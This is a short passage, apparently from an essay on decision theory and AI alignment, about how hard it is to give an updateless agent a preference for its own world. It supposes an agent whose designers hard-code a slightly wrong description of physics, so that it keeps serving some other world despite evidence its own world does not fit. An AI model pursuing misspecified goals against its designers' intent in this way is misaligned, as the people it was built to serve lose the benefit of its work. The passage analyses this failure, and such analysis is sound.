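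The preference is also hard to give to an updateless agent. Such an agent chooses its policy before observing which world it is in, so "my own world" doesn't yet refer to a particular world. Its designers could write a description of H's physics into its values and add a bonus of 2^200 for worlds that fit. But existing theories of physics are incomplete, and if the description was slightly wrong, the bonus would go to some other world that matched it exactly. The agent would keep serving that other world even after seeing that its own surroundings didn't fit the description.
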